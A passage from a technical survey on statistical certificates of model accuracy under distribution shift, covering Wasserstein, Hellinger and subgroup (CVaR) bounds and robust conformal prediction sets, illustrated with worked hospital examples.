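Sinha and colleagues avoid this difficulty by certifying a smooth loss instead of the error rate. They assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement, which limits how sharply the loss can curve upward. The cost must curve upward at least as sharply as half the squared distance. If $\lambda\ge K$, then $\lambda c$ curves upward at least as sharply as the loss, so $\ell(z')-\lambda\,c(z',z)$ is concave in $z'$. Every local maximum is therefore global, and gradient ascent can find it.

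ReLU networks fail this condition because their gradients jump, and the paper proves that finding the worst perturbation for them is NP-hard. It proposes using smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU) instead. Even then, $K$ can be very large for a deep network, which weakens the certificate. Since $\phi_\lambda$ is never smaller than the loss, the bound is at least $\mu+\lambda\rho$. If smoothness requires $\lambda=100$ and the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous once the radius $\rho$ reaches 0.01, which is a root-mean-square movement of only 0.1.

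The method therefore fixes $\lambda$ and accepts whatever radius results. Each training step has two parts:

1. Take a training example and use gradient ascent to find the perturbed version that maximises $\ell(z')-\lambda\,c(z',z)$.
2. Update the model to reduce its loss on the perturbed version.

The experiments used 15 ascent steps per example, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual. After training, the average transport cost of the perturbations gives a radius $\hat\rho$. At this radius, the dual formula with the chosen $\lambda$ equals the worst-case loss around the training sample. At other radii, the formula still gives a valid bound, but a looser one.

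The full certificate also needs an allowance for sampling error. Sinha and colleagues bound this error for every model in the class at once, so they can compute the guarantee from the training data. Their allowance grows with the number of parameters, and they concede that it may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications. They leave it out of their plots of the certificate.

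For a fixed model, the bound is easier to compute with an independent test set. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, then so does $\phi_\lambda$, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average. For a $\lambda$ chosen in advance, 10,000 test examples and 99% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is $0.015M$. This also avoids centring the set of distributions on the sample, which would need a much larger radius in high dimensions.

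The paper's experiments are small by current standards. In the first, a network with hidden layers of 4 and 2 units classifies points in the plane by their distance from the origin. The plotted certificate nearly matches the worst loss found on test data at radii close to $\hat\rho$. The second uses the handwritten digits of MNIST, on which every training method tested had at least 99% accuracy. The concavity condition held for 98% of the MNIST training examples. For the other 2%, gradient ascent may have missed the worst perturbation, so the plotted curve would not strictly be a proof even if it included the missing allowance. Sinha and colleagues say that with a smaller $\lambda$, which corresponds to larger shifts, their method becomes a heuristic like its competitors.

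### Making the model smooth by randomising its input

Adding noise when the model is used is another way to obtain smoothness. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) replace each input with a randomly altered copy and classify the copy. The probability of a correct answer then changes gradually as the input moves, even if the underlying network has abrupt boundaries. The guarantee requires no assumption about the network, but it applies only to the randomised model, so a hospital would have to use that version.

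The proof resembles that of the Lipschitz bound. Let $S(x)$ be the distribution of altered copies of $x$. If an input moves from $x$ to $x'$, its probability of a correct answer changes by at most the total variation distance between $S(x)$ and $S(x')$. Suppose this distance is at most $\psi(d(x,x'))$ for some increasing concave function $\psi$. Averaging over the cheapest transport plan and applying Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, gives

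$$\mathrm{accuracy}_Q\ \ge\ \mathrm{accuracy}_P-\psi(\rho).$$

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, $\psi(\rho)=\mathrm{erf}\big(\rho/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$. More noise makes the guarantee decline more slowly with distance, but it usually lowers the accuracy at zero distance.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of distance. With pixel noise of $\sigma=1$, the uniform brightening by 0.1 described earlier is a move of 5.5 units, so the formula allows accuracy to fall by 99 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues obtain useful bounds for visible changes by measuring distance along a chosen transformation instead. For colour shifts, they multiply the red, green and blue channels by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, rescale the image, and define distance as the length of the shortest $\theta$ that turns one image into the other. Doubling the red in every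 photograph is a move of at most 1, which can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at the noise level of $\sigma=10$ that they use in one comparison.

Noise of that size often changes the balance between channels by a factor of hundreds, so a typical altered copy keeps little more than one channel. The network has learned to classify almost without colour, and recolouring the photographs therefore does little harm. Two of the experiments take this idea to its limit:

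- **Hue.** Rotating the hue by a completely random angle gives the same distribution of copies whatever the original hue. Here $\psi=0$, and the certified accuracy is 87.9% for hue shifts of any size.
- **Colour balance.** Keeping one randomly chosen channel and deleting the other two has the same effect for colour shifts. The certified accuracy is 87.1% at every radius.

Both results are for a ResNet-110 network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds.

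These sets are only partly non-parametric. Each photograph can receive a different colour shift, in any pattern, including one that targets the photographs on which the model is weakest. But two images that differ in anything except the chosen transformation are infinitely far apart, so the 87.9% guarantee for the hue set does not cover a collection of recoloured photographs that are also slightly blurred. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that predefined distances may not suit more complicated shifts, such as weather patterns and facial expressions.

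The 2023 conference paper *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, by Kumar, Levine and colleagues, argues that its certificates are non-vacuous because the guaranteed accuracy exceeds the measured accuracy of an undefended model under a shift. The comparison supports that claim, but much of the advantage comes from training on altered images. In the plots in an earlier version of the paper, an ordinary model trained with the same kind of noise does about as well as the certificate or better for small shifts. Randomisation adds a proof that also covers shifts designed to cause errors, whereas the accuracies were measured under random shifts.

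The inequality also holds with $P$ and $Q$ swapped. Kumar and colleagues use this to study "unlearnable" datasets, whose publishers add small perturbations so that models trained on them fail on clean images. If the perturbations are small, accuracy on perturbed validation images gives a lower bound on accuracy on clean ones. The defence worked in the experiments, although the noise substantially reduced overall accuracy.

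### Certificates in embedding space

Smoothness is much easier to establish for the last layer of a network than for the whole network. *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) defines the Wasserstein set over embeddings just before the final layer. The rest of the model is linear, so the search for $\phi_\lambda$ is tractable for common losses and has an exact formula for the 0-1 loss. Certifying a model with 1,000 examples takes about a minute.

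One application of the certificate is domain generalisation, in which developers train a model on several source domains and hope it will work on a new one. In one experiment, the model is trained on cartoons and sketches of objects, then tested on photographs and paintings. In another, it is trained on upright digits and digits rotated by 15 degrees, then tested on larger rotations.

Embedding distances have no natural unit. Doubling every embedding and halving the final layer's weights leaves all predictions unchanged but doubles the distances. Mehra and colleagues therefore move each source embedding to the nearest point that the model misclassifies, and use the distance between the source and this altered distribution as the unit. The model has zero accuracy on the altered distribution, so at a normalised distance of 1 the correct bound on the error rate is always 100%.

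Real domains can lie farther away than that. At a normalised distance of about 1.2, one model's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% across domains. A set large enough to contain these domains gives a vacuous error bound by construction, even though the model was at least 75% accurate on each of them. The range also shows that embedding distance alone does not predict accuracy well.

A bound on the average loss can still be finite at such distances. The table compares measured and certified losses for two training methods, WM and G2DM, which both encourage the embeddings of the source domains to overlap.

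| Method and new domain | Accuracy | Measured loss | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WM, digits at 30 degrees | 92.1% | 0.26 | 1.87 |
| WM, photographs | 91.6% | 0.35 | 2.14 |
| G2DM, digits at 30 degrees | 93.9% | 0.24 | 4.54 |
| G2DM, photographs | 89.6% | 0.45 | 11.23 |

If these are cross-entropy losses, as their size suggests, three of the four certified values are higher than the loss of a classifier that gives every class equal probability, which is 2.30 on the ten digits and 1.95 on the seven kinds of object. Mehra and colleagues also train models to reduce the certified loss. For WM on the rotated digits, one setting lowers it from 1.87 to 0.80 but also lowers accuracy from 92.1% to 88.3%. A certified loss of 0.80 still does not limit the error rate, because a misclassified example can have a cross-entropy as low as 0.69.

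### Comparing Wasserstein and Hellinger certificates

Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger certificate with two Wasserstein certificates, that of Sinha and colleagues and one by Cranko and others that uses the Lipschitz constant of the model. The data formed two round Gaussian clouds in the plane, centred at $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$ with a standard deviation of 1. The shift moved every point by the same vector $\delta$, which makes both distances easy to calculate:

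$$W_2=\|\delta\|,\qquad H=\sqrt{1-e^{-\|\delta\|^2/8}}.$$

Here $W_2$ is the square root of the Wasserstein distance with squared cost. The models were small ELU networks with a smooth, bounded loss, since the Wasserstein certificates could not handle the larger networks in the paper's other experiments. All three bounds approached the source loss as the shift shrank to zero, but the certificate of Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous as the shift grew. Both Wasserstein bounds loosened as the networks became wider or deeper, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed because it depends on the network only through the mean and variance of the loss.

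The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the Hellinger method, and its data and shift were chosen for that paper. The effect of network size is still easy to explain, because the smoothness constants multiply from layer to layer. This is a weakness of the calculation rather than of Wasserstein sets, since the exact worst case over such a set depends on where the model makes errors, regardless of how many layers it has.

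The choice of data matters more, because Hellinger distance measures a movement relative to the spread of the data, and these clouds were wide enough to overlap heavily with their shifted versions. The table shows the effect for a classifier that divides the plane midway between the clouds when every point moves one unit to the right. It gives the exact worst-case error over the smallest set of each kind that contains this shift, for the original clouds and for clouds a tenth as wide.

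| Standard deviation of the clouds | Actual error after the shift | Hellinger bound | Wasserstein bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 36% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 28% |

The Hellinger bound is tighter for the wide clouds, even when both bounds are exact. When the narrow clouds shift, they barely overlap the source, so the Hellinger bound is vacuous, while the Wasserstein bound still excludes most of the possible error. A scanner that changes every image slightly resembles the case of the narrow clouds. Computing the Wasserstein bound in that case required only the distance from each point to a straight boundary, but analysts don't have the equivalent distances for a deep network in pixel space.

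## Bounding performance on unidentified subgroups and under partial shifts

A hospital may find it easier to require that a model work for every group that makes up at least a fifth of its patients than to judge whether a Hellinger radius of 0.1 is large enough for them. A subpopulation set expresses this requirement as an uncertainty set that contains every group above a chosen size, including groups nobody has thought to check.

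Such groups can arise from combinations of attributes. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) examined a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin and found large differences in error between groups when it considered age and race together instead of separately. Sometimes the attribute is missing from the data. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) notes that US lenders are not allowed to ask loan applicants about race except to show compliance with anti-discrimination rules.

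### The worst group of a given size

Let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of the source that a group may have. A distribution $Q$ belongs to the set if the source is a mixture $P=aQ+(1-a)Q'$, for some $a\ge\alpha$ and some distribution $Q'$ of the rest of the source. Equivalently, the density ratio $q/p$ is at most $1/\alpha$, so at $\alpha=20\%$ no kind of case can become more than five times as common as it is in the source. The mixture implies the bound because $aq\le p$, and so $q/p\le 1/a\le 1/\alpha$. Conversely, if the ratio is at most $1/\alpha$, then $p-\alpha q$ is never negative, and dividing it by $1-\alpha$ gives the density of a valid $Q'$.

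Write $(x)_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0. For any number $\eta$ and any $Q$ in the set,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \eta+\mathbb{E}_Q[(\ell-\eta)_+]\ \le\ \eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+].$$

The second step uses the limit on the density ratio. Minimising the right-hand side over $\eta$ gives the exact worst case, which finance researchers call the conditional value at risk (CVaR). This is the average loss over the $\alpha$ share of cases with the highest losses, and the minimising $\eta$ is the loss that separates them from the rest.

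For a model with error rate $e$, this worst case is $\min(1,\,e/\alpha)$. The worst group consists of the model's mistakes, plus enough correct cases to reach the required size, so an error rate of 5% gives a bound of 25% at $\alpha=20\%$ and 100% at $\alpha=5\%$. Two models that each make errors on 5% of patients get the same bound, even if one makes them at random and the other fails on every patient over 80. The same is true of the f-divergence bounds on error rates.

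### Groups defined by inputs or chosen attributes

Nobody can identify the group of mistakes without knowing the true diagnoses. The remedy is to let membership depend only on attributes $Z$, such as age, and not on whether the model was right. The loss of each case is then replaced by $\mu(Z)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell\mid Z]$, the average loss among cases with the same attributes:

$$W_\alpha=\inf_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\right\}.$$

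Averaging removes some of the variation in the loss, so this bound is never higher than the general one. Duchi and colleagues define groups by the model's inputs, while Li and colleagues let the evaluator choose any attributes, including ones the model does not use. The bound based on averages requires that cases with the same attributes have the same average loss in the target as in the source.

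Suppose a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, has an overall error rate of 5%. Its error rate varies with the patient's age and whether a clinician ordered a blood test.

| Patients | Share of source | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, untested | 45% | 2% |
| Younger, tested | 5% | 4% |
| Older, untested | 35% | 6% |
| Older, tested | 15% | 12% |

At $\alpha=20\%$, the worst group defined by both attributes contains all the older tested patients and some older untested ones. Its error rate is $(15\times12\%+5\times6\%)/20=10.5\%$, compared with 25% for arbitrary groups. If age alone defines the groups, the worst error falls to 7.8%, the average for older patients. The 7.8% bound relies on testing habits staying the same at each age. A hospital that treats only older patients and tests half of them would have an error rate of 9%, above the 7.8% bound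 but within the 10.5% one.

Li and colleagues also solve for $\alpha^*$, the smallest group size at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. If the highest acceptable error rate in the example is 10%, $\alpha^*$ is 22.5% for groups defined by age and testing and 50% for arbitrary groups.

### Estimating the loss of the worst group

A test set gives one loss per patient, while the formula for $W_\alpha$ needs the average loss for each combination of attributes. With many attributes, few patients share the same combination. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model $\hat\mu$ to predict the loss from $Z$ on one part of the data, then use the other part to estimate

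$$\hat\omega=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\mu)+\frac1n\sum_i\hat\tau(Z_i)\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\big).$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is $1/\alpha$ for patients in the predicted worst group and 0 for everyone else. The first term averages the predicted losses in that group, and the second corrects them using the observed losses. The predictions largely cancel, so the estimate is roughly the group's average observed loss. Under regularity conditions, the confidence interval narrows at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$, provided the errors of $\hat\mu$ shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$.

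This estimate tends to underestimate the worst-case loss. The selected group is only one of those in the set, so its true loss cannot exceed the worst case, apart from small errors in the cut-off. If $\hat\mu$ misses the group on which the model fails, the estimate will be too low. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, warn that regularisation, which keeps a fitted model simple, can smooth over rare groups with high losses.

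Li and colleagues also prove error bounds for finite samples, including one that can apply when $\hat\mu$ is a deep network. One term in this bound is

$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\,CB\left(\frac{2K\ln(2/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $B$ is the maximum loss, $K$ is the number of parts into which the data are split, $\delta$ controls the failure probability and $C$ is an unspecified constant. With $\alpha=20\%$, five parts, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, this term is 2.7 times the maximum loss if $C=1$. The result establishes that the estimate converges, but at this sample size it would not give a useful numerical certificate.

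The estimates can still help developers choose between models. On records of 4,788 warfarin patients, a linear model did about as well as three others even on the worst 5% of patients, although the loss for those patients was up to six times the average. Li and colleagues also compared four classifiers of land use in satellite images, all with about 60% accuracy on images from 2003 to 2013. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT, which was pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, had the lowest estimated worst-group loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT had the highest accuracy, 56% against 51% to 53% for the others. In Africa, the region with the lowest accuracy, it scored 38% against 31% to 33%. This is good evidence for the worst-group ranking in one comparison, but CLIP models already had a reputation for robustness, and a correct ranking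 does not show that the estimated limits held on the later images.

### Training for groups that nobody has labelled

Duchi and colleagues train a model to minimise the worst-case loss over groups defined by its inputs. If several people label each input, averaging the resulting losses gives a direct estimate of $\mu(x)$. A patient has only one outcome, however, so the method needs another way to separate a high expected loss from bad luck. It starts from the identity

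$$\mathbb{E}_P[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+]=\sup_{h:\,\mathcal X\to[0,1]}\mathbb{E}_P[h(X)(\ell-\eta)],$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of possible inputs. The right-hand side uses observed losses, and the function $h$ selects the inputs that receive weight. In a finite sample where every input is different, an unrestricted $h$ could select exactly the cases with high losses, which would bring back the bound for arbitrary groups.

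The method therefore requires $h$ to be smooth, so that similar inputs receive similar weights. A single mistake surrounded by correct cases then has little influence. The theory assumes that both the loss and its average given the inputs are Lipschitz with constant $L$. At $L=0$ the method reduces to ordinary training, and as $L$ grows it approaches training against arbitrary groups. The experiments used either a smoothness value chosen by cross-validation or a range of values. Neither approach proves that the value is large enough for a valid bound.

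To keep the computation tractable, the method minimises an upper bound on the worst-group loss. With the version used in most experiments, the statistical error in finding the best model shrinks as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $n$ data points and $d$ inputs. With ten inputs, halving this error could take 2,048 times as much data. An upper bound on the worst-group loss of a given model is easier to obtain because its error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$. Halving that error takes 16 times as much data, whatever the number of inputs.

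The method performed better in experiments than the slow rate suggests. In simulations with 50 inputs, it beat both ordinary training and training against arbitrary groups when there were more than 1,000 examples. In predicting how similar people judge two words to be, ordinary training did little better than chance on about the hardest 5% of word pairs. Training against arbitrary groups nearly halved the error, and the smooth version reduced it further.

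The results for predicting whether convicts would reoffend were more modest. Duchi and colleagues split the data in seven ways, for example by age or sex, and recorded the error of the worse half of each split. Training against arbitrary groups raised this error by 1 to 11 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The smooth version, at its better setting, lowered it by 1 to 3 points on six of the seven splits. These reductions are small compared with the original error rates of 38% to 45%.

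### Holding part of the distribution fixed

Sometimes an evaluator knows which part of the data will change. Two hospitals may serve similar patients but order tests differently. A set that also allows the patients to change would include many irrelevant targets. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore divide the variables into three parts: those whose distribution stays fixed ($F$), those that may change given the fixed ones ($W$), and the rest ($V$). Every target in their set has the form

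$$q(f,w,v)=p(f)\,q(w\mid f)\,p(v\mid w,f).$$

The worst group must contain the same share $\alpha$ of patients at each value of $F$, so the distribution of $F$ cannot change.

In the invented example, suppose the age distribution stays fixed and only testing can change, again with $\alpha=20\%$. The share of younger patients who are tested can rise from 10% to 50%, which gives them an error rate of 3%. The share of older patients who are tested can rise from 30% to 100%, which gives them an error rate of 12%. Each age group is half of the source, so the bound is 7.5%, down from 10.5% when the age distribution could change too.

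Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their method on a real sepsis model with data from two hospitals. Clinicians ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, while demographics and the rate of sepsis were similar. Using 10,000 patients from Hospital A, they held demographics and disease status fixed and let testing vary. When the worst group contained 39% of the patients, its testing rate was 23%, the same as Hospital B's. The model's estimated accuracy on that group roughly matched its actual accuracy at Hospital B.

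This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of similar hospitals, and choosing the 39% required knowing the testing rate at Hospital B. Accuracy is also a weak measure. Only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, and the method held disease status fixed, so a model that never diagnosed sepsis would have an accuracy of about 98% on every group in the set.

Li and colleagues dispute the statistical proof behind this estimator. The estimator estimates the cut-off $\eta$ separately, and they argue that errors in $\eta$ then need their own correction. The practical effect may be small, because the derivative of the dual formula with respect to $\eta$ is $1-\Pr(\mu\ge\eta)/\alpha$, which is zero at the correct cut-off. A small error in $\eta$ therefore changes the estimate only to second order.

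### Limiting changes in outcomes

Holding outcomes fixed for given inputs is often the hardest assumption to defend. People who answer an online health survey may be more anxious than others of the same age, sex and income, and no recorded attribute would reveal the difference. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, allow for such hidden differences by limiting how much the outcome probabilities can change at each input:

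$$\frac1\Gamma\ \le\ \frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\ \le\ \Gamma.$$

In the worst case, the outcomes with the highest losses become $\Gamma$ times as likely and the others become $1/\Gamma$ times as likely. The probabilities add up to 1 if the first group has probability $1/(\Gamma+1)$ in the source. The worst expected loss at input $x$ is therefore

$$\frac1\Gamma\,\mu(x)+\left(1-\frac1\Gamma\right)\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(\Gamma+1)}(\ell\mid x).$$

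For an error rate of at most $1/(\Gamma+1)$, this is simply $\Gamma$ times the source error.

In the sepsis example, $\Gamma=2$ doubles the overall error from 5% to 10% if the mix of patients stays the same. If groups defined by age and testing can also change, with $\alpha=20\%$, the bound rises from 10.5% to 21%. At $\Gamma=5$, holding the mix of patients fixed gives a bound of 25%, the same as for arbitrary groups. Changes in outcomes alone can produce that worst case, so holding the mix fixed helps only if a smaller $\Gamma$ is credible. Sahoo and colleagues argue that it often is, because $\Gamma$ has to cover only the differences the recorded inputs do not explain.

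| What may change | Highest error | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any group of at least 20% | 25% | The group exists within the source |
| Groups defined by age and testing | 10.5% | The error rate for each combination of age and testing stays the same |
| Groups defined by age | 7.8% | The error rate at each age stays the same |
| Testing at each age | 7.5% | The age distribution and the error rate for each combination stay the same |
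| Outcomes, with $\Gamma=2$ | 10% | The mix of patients stays the same, and no outcome becomes more than twice or less than half as likely |

Duchi and colleagues instead use an additive limit, assuming that a hidden variable changes the average loss at any given input by at most $\delta$. The worst-group loss then rises by at most $\delta$, so a $\delta$ of 3 percentage points would raise the 10.5% bound to 13.5%. Source data alone cannot establish either limit, because they don't include the hidden variable.

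Sahoo and colleagues trained models on an online survey with a response rate of 2% to 10% and tested them on a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. The outcome was a score for anxiety and depression, which they had to estimate for the telephone respondents from a related question. As $\Gamma$ increased, the loss on the telephone survey fell and then rose, while the loss on the online survey increased. The experiment supports training with a moderate allowance for hidden differences, but it did not test whether a bound calculated in advance would have covered the telephone loss. Calculating such a bound would also require the distribution of inputs in the telephone survey, which is not needed to train a sufficiently flexible model.

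### Gaps between known groups

A regulator checking whether a model treats two named groups equally may use a common criterion, equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same true positive and false positive rates. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people from each of several datasets and found that measured gaps could vary widely between samples, even with the same model. They propose to certify the largest gap over a Wasserstein set centred on the sample. Because the set is centred on the sample, its radius has to allow for sampling error as well as shift.

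Like Sinha and colleagues, they rule out moves that change a label, and they also rule out changes of group, so both frequencies stay as they are in the sample. If the cost is an ordinary distance, the set contains the distributions with these frequencies that satisfy

$$\sum_{a,y}p(a,y)\,W(Q_{a,y},P_{a,y})\ \le\ \rho,$$

where $P_{a,y}$ and $Q_{a,y}$ are the distributions of inputs for people in group $a$ with label $y$. Fixing the frequencies costs little for equalized odds, because the criterion compares rates within each label. However, the certificate depends on the recorded groups and labels being correct.

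The weights in the sum allow small groups to move much further than large ones. A group that makes up 5% of the data can move by an average of $20\rho$ if nobody else moves. To see the effect, consider the gap in approval rates between two groups with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$. Suppose a model approves half of each group, and people's distances from the decision boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 2 on both sides. Moving a group by an average distance $b$ can change its approval rate by $\sqrt{b/2}$. Dividing the movement between the groups in the most damaging way gives, for small radii,

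$$\text{worst gap}=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\frac1{p_1}+\frac1{p_2}\right)}.$$

At $\rho=0.01$, the certified gap is 14 percentage points for groups of equal size and 32 points if one group makes up 5% of the data, even though the source gap is zero in both cases. The increase comes from averaging movement over the whole population, and it occurs even without evidence that small groups shift more. An auditor could avoid it by setting a separate radius for each group.

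Ehyaei and colleagues also assume that people do not cluster too densely at the decision boundary, since a tiny shift could otherwise reverse many decisions. A small certified gap does not limit the error rate, because a model that misclassifies 40% of the people with each label in every group satisfies equalized odds perfectly.

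## Building prediction sets that keep their coverage

A bound on the error rate limits how often a model's single answer is wrong. Alternatively, the model can output a set of answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the truth. A model that predicts hospital stays might output "3 to 11 days" instead of "7 days", and an image classifier might list three species instead of one.

A prediction set's coverage is the probability that it contains the true answer. The user chooses a target coverage, such as 90%, and the method makes the sets large enough to reach it. This guarantee is useful only if the sets are reasonably small, because a set of every possible answer always contains the true one. Allowing for more distribution shift makes the sets larger, and at the extreme they include every answer.

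### Split conformal prediction

The standard way to build such sets is split conformal prediction, which works with any trained model:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training, called the calibration sample.
2. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when the answer $y$ fits the model's prediction for $x$ badly. For numerical predictions it can be the absolute error, and for a classifier it can be one minus the probability that the model gives to $y$.
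3. Compute the score of the true answer for each calibration example.
4. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, take the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score as the threshold. With 1,000 examples and 90% coverage, this is the 901st.
5. For a new input, output every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

In this section, $\alpha$ is the allowed share of misses, not the size of a group. The guarantee holds because the true answer's score for a new example is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,001 scores, so it is among the lowest 901 with probability $901/1001$, just over 90%. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality, so a poor model also produces valid sets, but they are large.

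The argument requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, which means reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the new example comes from another hospital where the model makes larger errors, its score is more likely to rank near the top, and the guarantee fails.

Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, and 80% of the source patients are younger and 20% are older. Suppose also that the absolute errors follow exponential distributions with a mean of 1.5 days for younger patients and 3 days for older ones. The 90% threshold is then 4.2 days, so each interval is the prediction plus or minus 4.2 days. These intervals cover 94% of younger patients but only 75% of older ones, because the guarantee is an average over all patients. If older patients later make up half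 of the total, coverage falls to 84%, even though the predictions for each group are as good as before.

Cauchois and colleagues demonstrated the problem on nine regression datasets. They reweighted the test examples towards one end of the direction in which the inputs vary most. Even for small shifts, intervals designed for 95% coverage often fell short, sometimes far short.

### Worst-case quantiles over an f-divergence set

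Cauchois and colleagues look for a threshold that gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ on every target in an f-divergence set. A prediction set either contains the truth or misses it, so the two-outcome calculation for error rates also applies to the share of misses. For a threshold with coverage $\beta$ on the source, let $g(\beta)$ be the lowest coverage that this calculation allows on any target in the set. The method finds the $\beta$ at which $g(\beta)=1-\alpha$ and uses the $\beta$-quantile of the source scores as the threshold. The worst-case quantile is therefore an ordinary quantile of the source scores at a level above $1-\alpha$. This level depends on $f$, $\rho$ and $\alpha$, but not on the model or the data, so an analyst only has to change one number in split conformal prediction.

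For the chi-squared divergence with $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$,

$$g(\beta)=\beta-\sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}.$$

With $\rho=0.05$ and a target coverage of 90%, setting $g(\beta)=0.9$ gives $1.1\beta^2-1.9\beta+0.81=0$. The larger root is 0.961, so the threshold is roughly the 96.1% quantile. Cauchois and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence with a factor of one half, but print this closed form beside $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, which omits it. Without the half, the formula should have $\rho$ in place of $2\rho$, which gives 94.9%. Earlier sections also omit the half, so the radius of 0.05 used here corresponds to 0.10 there.

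In the hospital example, the higher quantile raises the threshold from 4.2 to 6.2 days and makes every interval 48% wider. If no shift occurs, the intervals cover 96.1% of patients instead of the intended 90%. If the shift is larger than the chosen radius, the guarantee weakens gradually. The table gives the lowest possible coverage for each actual shift, ignoring sampling error.

| Actual chi-squared shift, with the half | Ordinary 90% sets | Sets built for a radius of 0.05 |
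|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 77% | 87% |
| 0.20 | 71% | 84% |

In practice, the calibration sample replaces the source distribution. Cauchois and colleagues prove that this lowers the guaranteed coverage by at most a constant divided by $n+1$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples. For the 96.1% threshold and 1,000 examples, the loss is less than 0.2 percentage points, and raising the level slightly removes it.

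Distant targets require much more calibration data. The network that could distinguish Mount Sinai's chest X-rays from NIH's implies a chi-squared divergence of at least about 4,200 between them, defined without the factor of 1/2 and ignoring sampling error. To guarantee 90% coverage for every distribution within that divergence, the threshold would have to be the 99.9998% quantile of the calibration scores. A sample needs about 420,000 films or more to contain a score at that level, but the network's test used only 8,388 from Mount Sinai. With fewer films than needed, the method has to return every possible answer.

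### Total variation and small movements

The theorem of Cauchois and colleagues requires $f(t)$ to grow faster than $t$, which excludes total variation, but that case is simple to calculate directly. A total variation shift of $\rho$ can lower the probability of any event by at most $\rho$, so $g(\beta)=\beta-\rho$. Keeping 90% coverage under a shift of 5 percentage points therefore requires the 95% quantile instead of the 90% quantile, which raises the threshold in the hospital example to 5.6 days.

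If the target can be at a total variation distance of 0.10 or more from the source, prediction sets with guaranteed 90% coverage must include every possible answer. At that distance, a tenth of the target cases could score above any threshold, which would use up the 10% allowance for misses. The tumour classifier's worse new hospital was at a distance of at least 0.29, so guaranteeing 90% coverage over a total variation set that includes this hospital would require answering "tumour or no tumour" for every patch.

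Total variation also treats a tiny change in every score as a complete change of distribution. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, avoid this by using sets with two parameters. All the probability mass can move by up to $\varepsilon$, and a share $\rho$ of it can move anywhere. The formal condition is that some transport plan $\gamma$ between $P$ and $Q$ satisfies

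$$\Pr\nolimits_\gamma\big(\|Z-Z'\|>\varepsilon\big)\le\rho.$$

A Lévy-Prokhorov set with $\varepsilon=0$ is a total variation set. With $\rho=0$ it is a $W_\infty$ Wasserstein set, which limits the longest move instead of the average one. Unlike KL and chi-squared sets, Lévy-Prokhorov sets can include target distributions with values that never occurred in the source.

The corrected threshold follows from a short argument about the scores. Let $S$ be a source score and $S'$ the target score paired with it by the transport plan. If $S\le q-\varepsilon$ and the score moves by no more than $\varepsilon$, then $S'\le q$. Larger moves have probability at most $\rho$, so

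$$Q(S'\le q)\ \ge\ P(S\le q-\varepsilon)-\rho.$$

The right-hand side is at least $1-\alpha$ when $q-\varepsilon$ is the $(1-\alpha+\rho)$-quantile of the source scores. The threshold is therefore

$$q=\mathrm{Quantile}_{1-\alpha+\rho}(P)+\varepsilon.$$

No smaller threshold works for every target in the set. Some targets need a threshold arbitrarily close to this one, and they can be built by raising every score by $\varepsilon$ and then moving a share $\rho$ of the scores from just below the threshold up to it. With a finite sample, Aolaritei and colleagues raise the quantile level by a further $(2+\rho-\alpha)/n$, which is about 0.2 percentage points for 1,000 examples.

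In the hospital example, allowing all errors to change by half a day and 5% of them to change arbitrarily gives a threshold of $5.6+0.5=6.1$ days. Increasing $\varepsilon$ raises the threshold by the same amount, but the effect of increasing $\rho$ depends on how far apart the highest scores are and becomes unlimited as $\rho$ approaches $\alpha$.

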